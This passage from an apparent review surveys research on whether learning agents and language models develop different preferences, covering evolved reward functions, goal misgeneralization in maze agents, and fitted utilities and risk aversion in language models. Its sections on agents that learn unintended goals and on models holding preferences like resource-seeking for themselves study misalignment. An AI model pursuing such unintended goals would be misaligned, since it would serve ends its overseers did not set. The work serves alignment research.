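In other experiments, selection acts on the reward functions of learning agents. The reward function guides an agent's learning during its life, and a separate measure of fitness determines which reward functions are selected.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulated a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it plans using only its current position, ignoring where it has just been. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

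| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: 0.147 for eating, 0.989 for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating keeps expecting food where it found some before, and gets stuck. The best reward function includes a reward for novelty, which makes the bird search systematically. This is a working example of Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that an agent with an imperfect understanding of its world does better if it values some acts for themselves. The reward for novelty makes up for the bird's poor memory, so a bird that remembered which corridors it had searched would need that reward less. A population whose members differed in memory could therefore need several reward functions to pursue the same kind of fitness.

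Singh and colleagues searched for the single best reward function rather than simulating a population. Such a search does not show how close the other reward functions came to the best. In another experiment, they compared 54,000 reward functions for an agent that had to open boxes to eat. The best one changed when the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, so the best reward function depended on the environment. They did not test whether several reward functions could persist in one environment.

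In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved a population of fifty agents that played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer nearby, so greedy players exhaust the supply. Each agent earned a reward for its own apples, plus an internal reward. A small neural network with evolved weights calculated the internal reward from how well all five players had been doing.

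Without internal rewards, groups earned a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When each agent had its own reward network and groups formed at random, evolution produced selfish rewards. Groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. They did much better when the program put the most cooperative agents together, as one would expect from Alger and Weibull's work on assortative matching. Randomly formed groups did equally well if all five players used the same reward network and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total.

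In that last arrangement, Wang and colleagues gave the players in a group the same reward function, so the shared function is not evidence that selection produces uniformity. The players still wanted different states of the world, because the network treated a player's own reward separately from the others' and each player also wanted apples for itself.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' success rewarding, while Harvest seemed to need a more complicated function that discouraged overharvesting. Some of the networks' weights took arbitrary positive values because random grouping put little selective pressure on them. The agents' rewards may still have been alike, since different weights can produce the same output. For example, doubling the weights and bias leading into a unit of such a network and halving the weight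 leading out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Running the networks on the same situations and comparing their outputs would show whether the surviving rewards were alike.

More recent work has evolved reward functions that remain varied. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses language models to write reward functions as short programs. It trains a new agent on each function, then tests every agent on every function in the population. A reward function survives if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent and higher than random behaviour. In one environment, this produced agents that made the same simulated body gallop backwards, crawl or jump on the spot.

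Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by comparing agents' scores across all the reward functions. Two agents with the same pattern of scores have a distance of 0, and two that each do best on their own function and worst on the other's have a distance of 1. The final average distance was 0.38 across four environments. A language model acted as planner, monitoring diversity and requesting new kinds of reward. The average was 0.22 without the planner, and 0.16 when the system wrote new rewards without using existing ones as parents. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three runs per environment and its agents faced a different set of reward functions.

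The survival rule also protects variety. A reward for crawling survives if its agent crawls well, and it doesn't have to outscore a reward for jumping on a shared measure. Animals have no such protection, because they are all selected on the same measure, how many descendants they leave. Variety can still shrink under Bolouri and colleagues' rule when one agent beats several specialists on their own rewards. This happened in a card game until the planner requested new kinds of reward. Final diversity in the same game also depended on the language model, reaching 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, more than twice the figure with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

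### Differences that the designer assigns

A programmer can reward agents for being different or let differences develop through experience. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, recommend the second approach for studying animals, because they consider optimising directly for diversity biologically implausible. They also point out that reinforcement learning studies usually report the best or average agent, and that agents trained together often share network parameters. Such reporting hides individual differences and sharing parameters restricts them, so the lack of reported variety in this field is weak evidence that training makes agents alike.

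McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, assigned differences directly. They described how reward is divided in a group by an angle $\theta$, whose tangent is the average reward of the other players divided by the agent's own. Each agent had a preferred angle $\theta^*$: 0° if it wanted everything for itself, 45° if it wanted equal shares, and 90° if it wanted the others to have everything. Its utility was

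$$U=r-w\,|\theta^*-\theta|$$

where $r$ is its own reward from the game and $w$ is the strength of its social preference. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. In 12 populations per game, all the agents had the same preferred angle, and in 80 the angles varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward for some of these populations, with equality in brackets (1 means that everyone earned the same).

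| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in the Harvest variant and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But the populations also differed in their average angle, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The uniform populations were at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had averages from 15° to 75°. Their average angles match only at 45°, where the mixed populations' advantage of 98 in the Harvest variant is well within the standard deviation of 236 between them. The striking result in Cleanup came from mixed populations averaging 75°, and McKee and colleagues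 trained no uniform population at that angle for comparison.

The experiment can't show that selection would maintain a mixture either, because the agents' preferred angles never changed. Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and left more of the reward to others. If agents that collected more apples reproduced more, selection within the population would probably favour those that let others clean.

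Agents also developed differences in behaviour that the designer had not built in. In the populations of pure altruists, most agents worked for the common good and a few specialised in collecting the apples. Each could score well either by eating apples or by making sure that others got them, and training led different agents to different solutions. An observer who saw only their behaviour would probably conclude that some were selfish and others generous, although they all had the same utility function. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents a method that estimates each agent's altruism from its behaviour. Applied to a population like this one, such a method could give different estimates for agents with the same utility function.

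Much recent work gives training partners different rewards so that agents learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses 24 partners, each with a different combination of encouraged and discouraged behaviours, and cites an earlier finding that such partners cover a wider range of strategies than those produced by two other methods. But a wider spread of rewards doesn't always help. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), choosing partners' rewards at random gave a high standard deviation but also clusters of near-duplicates, and some of the rewards led to very poor performance.

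A single agent can also learn to behave in varied ways. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary training averages contradictory reward functions, so they cancel out. A model trained with the paper's alternative method on mathematics problems, using four reward functions that each favoured correct answers of a different length, learned to give answers of all four lengths. It was correct as often as a model trained in the ordinary way. Copies of it would differ in behaviour only by chance, like Brennan and Lo's nesting animals.

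### Different goals from the same reward

Agents trained with the same reward can acquire different goals, because several goals may earn that reward equally well in training, as in the earlier example of the red goal square. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a video game in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin. It missed the coin less often when they had placed it at random in more of the training levels.

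This kind of ambiguity can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal, but different agents may still learn the same one. If "move right" is easier to learn than "reach the coin", every agent may learn to move right. Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Agents from several training runs reliably went for the gem.

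In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this experiment in a smaller maze, which made training about 60 times faster. They trained over 1,000 agents in all. In each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determined their networks' initial weights and the mazes they trained on. Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it and others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents had not lost any skill.

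The agents differ because they see yellow as a combination of red and green, so each can learn to find a yellow line through its red channel, its green channel or both. An agent that relies on green will go to a green line, while one that relies on red will ignore the line and go to the gem.

A simple model shows how an agent's starting weights can determine whether it prefers red or green. Suppose the agent multiplies its red and green signals by two weights and adds the results, and training adjusts the weights until the total for a yellow line is 1. If the line produces a signal of 1 in both channels, training changes both weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between them remains. An agent that starts with weights of 0.1 for red and 0 for green ends with 0.55 and 0.45, and responds more strongly to a red line than to a green one. An agent that starts with the weights swapped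 ends with the opposite preference, although both agents give the same totals for the yellow line throughout training.

Now suppose the red signal is twice as strong. Training then changes the red weight twice as fast, and from the same two starting points, the red channel eventually supplies 84% of one agent's response and 72% of the other's, so both agents now prefer red. Random starts therefore lead to different preferences only if training has no strong bias towards one of the goals that fit. The textured backgrounds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments may have created such a bias, because their colours were unevenly distributed between the channels. With plain black backgrounds instead, the results for red and green lines became much more alike, and the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

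It is debatable whether these agents have different utility functions. An agent that uses only its green channel may not register a red line on a black background, so its choice of the gem could reflect what it can see rather than what it wants. Agents can also behave differently because their experiences have given them different beliefs. Govoni and colleagues describe the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that has one bad experience with an option avoids it and never learns that it is usually good. Two agents with the same reward could therefore develop different habits only because one was unlucky early on.

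Goals that fit the same training can also differ by degree. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples while monsters chase them, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps could do well by preferring shields to apples all the time, only when monsters were present, or under any rule in between. The agents earned reward for apples and never for shields, so the training did contain information that distinguished these goals, but which goal an agent had hardly affected its success.

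A designer can make agents' goals more alike by including more situations where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this by concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The method can help only if the environment can generate levels that separate the goals. If a coin could appear only at the far right, no choice of levels would distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that wants to move right.

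Some differences are also so rare that a small experiment would probably miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. One of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one in 512 is the true frequency of such agents, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing one.

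## Whether separately trained language models have the same preferences

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents came to prefer different objects although they differed only in their random seeds. Large language models from different developers also differ in their network designs, the text used for pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and the methods used to turn the result into an assistant. Their preferences might still be similar, because their pre-training text overlaps and they do similar jobs as assistants. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between outcomes, and some have found that preferences converge while others have found large differences.

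### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and they asked it in both orders because many models favour one letter.

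To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model in which the utility of outcome $x$ varies from occasion to occasion around a mean $m_x$, with variance $v_x$. The model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

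Suppose a model chooses a kayak over ten terabytes of cloud storage 73% of the time, and the storage over \$10 also 73% of the time. If every utility has a variance of 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. A gap of 0.6 between the means then gives each percentage, since $\Phi(0.6)$ is about 0.73. The mean utilities could be 0.6 for the kayak, 0 for the storage and −0.6 for the \$10. With these utilities, the model should choose the kayak over the \$10 about 88% of the time, since $\Phi(1.2)$ is about 0.88. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it usually takes the \$10, its preferences form a cycle and no utility function fits them well.

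Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked models about only a selection, focusing on pairs whose utilities seemed close. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Larger models' fitted utilities also more accurately predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting.

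### Utility convergence

The main text of *Utility Engineering* reports experiments on 18 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and 5 proprietary ones, though an appendix lists 28 open-weight models. Mazeika and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities, which is 1 when the utilities are proportional, even if their scales differ. They then ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that higher-scoring models tended to have utilities more similar to each other's, including across model families. They call this pattern utility convergence.

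Mazeika and colleagues conjecture that the models' preferences converge because their pre-training data overlap. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it. All the models they compared are chat models, which developers also train to behave as helpful assistants. The list is also narrow, since 23 of the 28 open-weight models come from Meta or Alibaba. Testing the conjecture would require training models of the same design on different text and comparing them before and after the assistant training.

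Some of the convergence may occur because more capable models answer with less random error. Such error lowers correlations between models' utilities, as it does between measures of human risk taking, and the less capable models contradicted themselves more often. Suppose the underlying utilities of any two models correlate at 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.32 if the reliability of each model's fitted utilities is 0.4, and 0.72 if it is 0.9. The observed correlation would therefore more than double even though the underlying utilities were no more alike. An investigator could check for this by estimating each model's reliability from separate wordings of the questions and correcting the similarities for it.

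Measured agreement between models also depends on which outcomes are compared. The list includes an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which any model with common sense will rank below receiving a horse. If four-fifths of the variance in each model's utilities came from judgements that all models share, and the rest were specific to that model, two models' utilities would correlate at 0.8. If utilities were also normally distributed, the two models would put a random pair of outcomes in the same order about 80% of the time. But they would agree only half the time about two outcomes that were equally good according to the shared judgements.

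But obvious cases can't explain all of the agreement between models. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. Most of the models clustered together, even though people disagree sharply about such proposals.

Two models with perfect similarity could still prefer different states of the world, because many of the outcomes begin with "You receive" or "You become", and "you" refers to whichever model is answering. The models could therefore be rivals, like two copies of an agent that seeks resources for itself.

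### Risk aversion in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured curvature instead of rankings. They offered seven open-weight and five proprietary models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in per cent. The model had to answer with a single letter. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

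$$V=m-\beta\,(m^2+s^2)$$

which is the expected value of the quadratic utility function $u(x)=x-\beta x^2$ for a return of $x$ per cent. A larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion. The log-odds of choosing one portfolio over another are $\kappa$ times the difference in value, so $\kappa$ measures how consistently the model follows its preference.

For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster calculated the log-odds of choosing A over B directly from the logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next word or letter. The log-odds are exactly the difference between the logits for A and B, so no choices had to be sampled. For the proprietary models, they estimated the log-odds from repeated answers.

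All twelve models were risk averse, with values of $\beta$ from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. An agent with a $\beta$ of about 0.0037 is indifferent between a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%. With the fitted values of $\beta$ and $\kappa$, Qwen takes the riskier portfolio about 58% of the time and Ministral about 23%.

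These coefficients translate roughly into CRRA terms. If the portfolio is the agent's entire wealth, relative risk aversion near a return of zero is $200\beta$, so it ranges from about 0.6 to 2.3. That is close to the range of 0 to 2 that Heller and Nehama derived for evolved agents. The match is probably a coincidence, because nothing in the training of language models resembles the shared reproductive risks in their argument.

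Buchanan and Foster describe the range as variation between AI developers, but models from the same developer also differed considerably. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a $\beta$ of 0.0091 in its 8-billion-parameter version and 0.0048 in its 70-billion-parameter version, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had 0.007 and GPT-4o mini 0.004. The three highest values all came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Without them, the highest value is a little over twice the lowest, rather than nearly four times. Larger models may therefore be more alike in risk aversion as well as in their rankings, but twelve models are too few to establish this, and the lowest value also came from a small model.

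### Why rankings can agree when risk attitudes differ

Utility convergence is compatible with a fourfold range of risk aversion. Two models can agree about almost every outcome and still differ in the curvature of their utility functions, which affects how they choose between gambles. For example, if one agent with a $\beta$ of 0.0031 and another with a $\beta$ of 0.0114 assign utilities to sure returns from 2% to 18%, both prefer higher returns to lower ones, and their utilities correlate at about 0.999. A test like the one for utility convergence would class them as nearly identical, although they would choose different portfolios.

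Whether models share a functional form is a separate matter. Mazeika and colleagues fitted several forms to particular kinds of outcome. For quantities of a good, such as a number of lives saved, they used

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

and it often fitted very well, though they dropped cases where it did not. For money at different dates, they compared exponential discounting, in which each month's delay removes the same fraction of value, with hyperbolic discounting, in which the fraction falls as the delay grows. The hyperbolic form fitted better as models became more capable and the exponential form fitted worse. The comparison left out models that gave no consistent discount curve, so it shows what form the consistent models share rather than how common the form is.

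The logarithmic form also produces some large exchange rates. GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two goods have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. When $a$ is 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 in utility gives a rate of ten to one. Two models could therefore have similar utilities for every outcome but very different exchange rates.

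Buchanan and Foster's quadratic form can only be an approximation. The function $x-\beta x^2$ peaks at $x=1/(2\beta)$, which is 44% for Ministral, so the fitted function implies that a sure return of 60% is worse than one of 44%. For the open-weight models, the form explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in log-odds on the portfolio pairs that Buchanan and Foster chose for estimating $\beta$ precisely, but between 48% and 71% on pairs drawn at random. The models seem to dislike risk, but these results don't show that they share a quadratic utility function.

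### Rewording the question

The differences between models would be more convincing if they persisted when the wording changed. Buchanan and Foster repeated their test on the open-weight models with the portfolios in a compact, table-like format, and again with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". They also asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before answering. The table gives the estimates of $\beta$.

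| Model | Main wording | Compact table | Neutral synonyms | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | not tested |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | not tested |
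| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

The compact table made Llama 3.1 8B almost risk neutral, a change larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse of the twelve models under the main wording. Ministral's coefficient, the highest in the study, fell by more than half under either alternative.

Biologists' measure of repeatability applies here if the three wordings are treated as three occasions. Across all seven models, repeatability is about zero, meaning that changing the wording moves the coefficient as much as changing the model does. But Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B cause nearly all the instability. For the other five models, repeatability is about 0.66, well above the average of 0.37 for animal behaviour. Excluding the two least stable models after seeing the results biases this figure upward, though there is a reason to treat them differently. They have the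 lowest values of $\kappa$, so they respond only weakly to expected return. Since $\beta$ is the response to risk divided by the response to return, a small change in a weak response to return can change $\beta$ a lot.

Rankings of outcomes seem to be more robust than estimates of curvature. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini their questions in seven languages, with altered punctuation and spelling, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities correlated highly across these variations. Only a large disturbance reverses a preference between outcomes that are far apart, whereas an estimate of curvature depends on exactly where a model switches from one portfolio to another.

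### Survey answers from 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 language models questions based on the World Values Survey, querying each about 150,000 times. They scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and compared them with answers from about 95,000 people. They report that the leading models form a tight cluster outside the range of human variation, and most resemble a type of person, about a tenth of the human sample, who values stimulation, power and self-direction.

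The reported distances suggest that the cluster is looser than this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 units from the human average and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is 0.536, so the two models must be at least 0.969 units apart. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484. If the two measures use the same scale, as they appear to, these models differ from each other at least twice as much as any two countries do. Nine of the twelve leading models listed as closed-source are closest to the same human type, but six of those nine are GPT models from OpenAI. The tight cluster comes from a method that reduces ten dimensions to two and can distort distances.

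Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence about causes. Assistant training narrowed the spread of a model's answers and shifted their average in a direction that depended on the developer. The shift was almost directly towards the human average in Qwen models, but well away from it in early Llama models. Successive versions within a family also differed. So even if pre-training data make models more alike, later training can shift them in different directions.

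Survey answers are not utilities, because someone who rates both security and achievement as very important has not shown how much of one they would give up for the other. Two models could also make the same choices but differ in how readily they use the ends of a rating scale.

### Predictions about other people

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports the least agreement between models, but it measured their predictions of people's choices rather than their own preferences. The researchers gave nine open-weight models a traveller's age, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. They asked similar questions about restaurants and consumer products.

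Each model gave much the same leading answers when asked repeatedly, but these answers differed between models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Between Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.50, whereas changing the traveller's description or circumstances moved a single model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. Two Llama models named the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, though this strict test counts models that share four of the five as disagreeing. The differences were smaller within the Qwen and Mistral families.

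These answers are beliefs about other people, so two models with identical utility functions could give different answers because they had learned different things about air travel, or because one was worse at assigning probabilities to 300 options. The finding is a good reason not to treat language models as interchangeable substitutes for survey respondents, as Huang and colleagues argue, but it is not evidence against utility convergence.

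### Option order and irrelevant alternatives

All these comparisons assume that each model has preferences to compare. Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption by checking whether the models' choices changed when they should not. The models did well on some of the tests. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and most models rarely showed circular preferences.

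When the two portfolios were identical, a model that doesn't favor either letter should have chosen A and B equally often, but many models didn't. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, with roughly a 58–42 split, while Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each nearly always chose the same letter. This is harmless when the options are identical, and position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. But when the options differed and neither was clearly better, the open-weight models chose by position in 14% of cases, and in 42% when the options were about equally attractive.

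Mazeika and colleagues saw the same pattern and interpreted it as a way of expressing indifference. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Asking each question in only one order could therefore make two indifferent models appear to have opposite preferences. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

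A bias toward option A can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model's preference for outcome $x$ adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and its bias adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing A. The model will choose $x$ about 98% of the time when $x$ is option A and 12% of the time when it is option B. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, but without the bias the model would choose $x$ 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in the open-weight models by averaging the log-odds instead of the choices. Without that correction, two models with the same preferences but different biases will seem to have preferences of different strengths.

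Adding a third portfolio caused more inconsistency. A third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster score how well models meet this condition from 0 to 1, and the scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even split into 94–6.

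The scores are a poor guide to which models have stable preferences. They depend on changes in log-odds, and the same change in underlying value produces a larger change in log-odds in a model with a higher $\kappa$. Llama 3.1 8B, with the lowest $\kappa$, gets the best score partly because it responds weakly to everything, yet its risk aversion nearly vanished when the wording changed. Gemma 4 has the highest $\kappa$ and the worst score, but its risk aversion was the most stable.

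### Preferences that do not act as incentives

If a fitted utility function describes what a model wants in general, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used the same Thurstonian method to fit utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting.

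They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promised outcome.

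| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the promise of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing. A plea for effort did improve their work, so the models were not already writing as well as they could, and the judges could recognise better writing. The models' work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences entirely.

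Zhou and Ackerman found that high-ranked outcomes did not improve the work compared with offering no outcome at all. This counts against the objection that even the low-ranked outcomes were worth working for. In three of the four subject areas, every outcome consisted of lives saved, so an agent that cared about saving lives might do its best whether an outcome was ranked high or low. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, and people too work less hard for prizes they think are imaginary. The harmful outcomes could have lowered quality without being believed if training had taught the models to avoid anything connected with such outcomes.

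The result limits what we can conclude from a fitted utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models also chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. But naming a painting is a stated choice, and a model can represent how good an outcome is without working to bring it about. Two models with different fitted utilities for nationalities might therefore write equally good essays whichever nationality benefited. A difference in risk aversion is more likely to matter, because picking a portfolio for a user is the same kind of choice that Buchanan and Foster measured.

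### Training runs and model generations

A released language model usually comes from a single main training run, so comparing released models can't separate the effects of the developer's methods from those of chance. For example, two Qwen models with coefficients of 0.0031 and 0.0033 differ in size and in the random numbers that set their initial parameters and the order of their training data. Either difference, or the wording of the question, could explain the gap between the coefficients.

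To measure the effect of chance, a developer would have to train the same design on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, and fit utilities to each result. If models from different developers differed no more than these reruns did, there would be no reason to attribute a model's particular preferences to its developer. The maze experiments suggest that seeds matter most when several goals do equally well in training. A large collection of text leaves little doubt that an asteroid impact is bad, but it may not settle whether a kayak is better than cloud storage or how much risk to take with a portfolio. If so, changing the seed would alter close choices and risk attitudes more than broad rankings. Retraining large models is expensive, but small models would be enough for a first test.

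The evidence also comes from different generations of models. The newest that Mazeika and colleagues tested date from late 2024. Buchanan and Foster's sample includes GPT-4o, from 2024, as well as the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. Zhang and colleagues include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Zhou and Ackerman's models are of similar age or newer. The evidence that utilities converge therefore comes from the oldest sample, and the trend may not continue in later models. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, while Buchanan and Foster's main results are based on the first letter a model produces without reasoning. When they asked four models to reason first, the two highest coefficients fell and the other two rose, which reduced the ratio of the highest to the lowest from nearly 4 to about 2.5.

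## How far copies of one language model differ

A developer can run thousands of agents on one set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Every agent starts as the same model, so differences in pre-training text or pre-training seed can't explain why two of them choose differently. They may do so because the model picks its words partly at random, because each agent builds up its own history, or because someone gives them different instructions or trains some of the copies further.

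### Chance and history

Copies that receive the same text calculate the same logits for every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model then picks among them. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model:

$$U_i=u_i+\tau\epsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of option $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh random draw for each choice. Suppose portfolio A's logit is one unit higher than portfolio B's. If two copies each answer once, they disagree about 39% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 21% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, every copy picks A. This disagreement is not preference heterogeneity, because at any given temperature every copy has the same probability of picking A.

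Chance has longer-lasting effects when agents remember what has happened to them. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 100 copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a foraging game that 764 people had also played. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations. It earned $x^2$ points for choosing location $x$, but higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator, and it lost 10 points if attacked. The agents had to learn the chances of attack from experience, and every prompt included a table of the agent's own earlier rounds. The temperature was 1.

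Okada and colleagues assumed that the value of a location to an agent is

$$V(x)\,x^{2\theta}-\bigl(1-V(x)\bigr)\,10^{\theta}$$

where $V(x)$ is the agent's current estimate of the chance that location $x$ is safe. An agent with $\theta=1$ is risk neutral, and one with a lower $\theta$ is risk averse. The copies had an average $\theta$ of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19, while the people averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.33. The copies were thus slightly more cautious than people and a little over half as varied.

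Even this probably overstates how much the copies' preferences differed. They had the same weights and instructions, so the spread in $\theta$ must come from chance in their choices, luck with the predators, and error in fitting the model to each agent's record. The other fitted parameters support this. The standard deviation of the learning rate was 0.29 among the copies and 0.34 among people, although the copies had no built-in difference in how fast they learned. If luck and error affected the human estimates of $\theta$ as much as they affected the copies', the standard deviation of lasting differences would be about 0.27 among people and zero among copies.

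In the fitted learning model, luck can quickly give identical agents different beliefs. An agent starts by giving location 5 a 56% chance of being safe. At the copies' average learning rate, this estimate falls to 16% if a predator attacks there in the first round and rises to 87% if none does. Later outcomes count for less, so an unlucky agent may avoid a good location for some time, as in the hot stove effect. Deleting the agents' history tables would remove this difference in belief.

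### Widening the spread with personas

Okada and colleagues wanted to see how pairs of agents with different attitudes to risk compromised, so they needed more variety than had arisen by chance. They added a persona to each agent's prompt, a sentence or two describing its general attitude to risk without mentioning the game. They first tried eight wordings on 50 agents each, and the average $\theta$ for each wording ranged from 0 to 1.46.

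The effect of a persona's wording was hard to predict. Two wordings that plainly favoured safety made every agent choose location 1 in every round, so Okada and colleagues dropped them. For their "averse" persona, they instead used a text that recommends seeking the highest average payoff and weighing gains and losses equally. Read literally, this describes risk neutrality, but the agents who received it had an average $\theta$ of 0.33.

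| Group | Attitude in the persona | Average $\theta$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies without a persona | none | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| "Averse" copies | seek the highest average payoff | 0.33 | about 0.27 |
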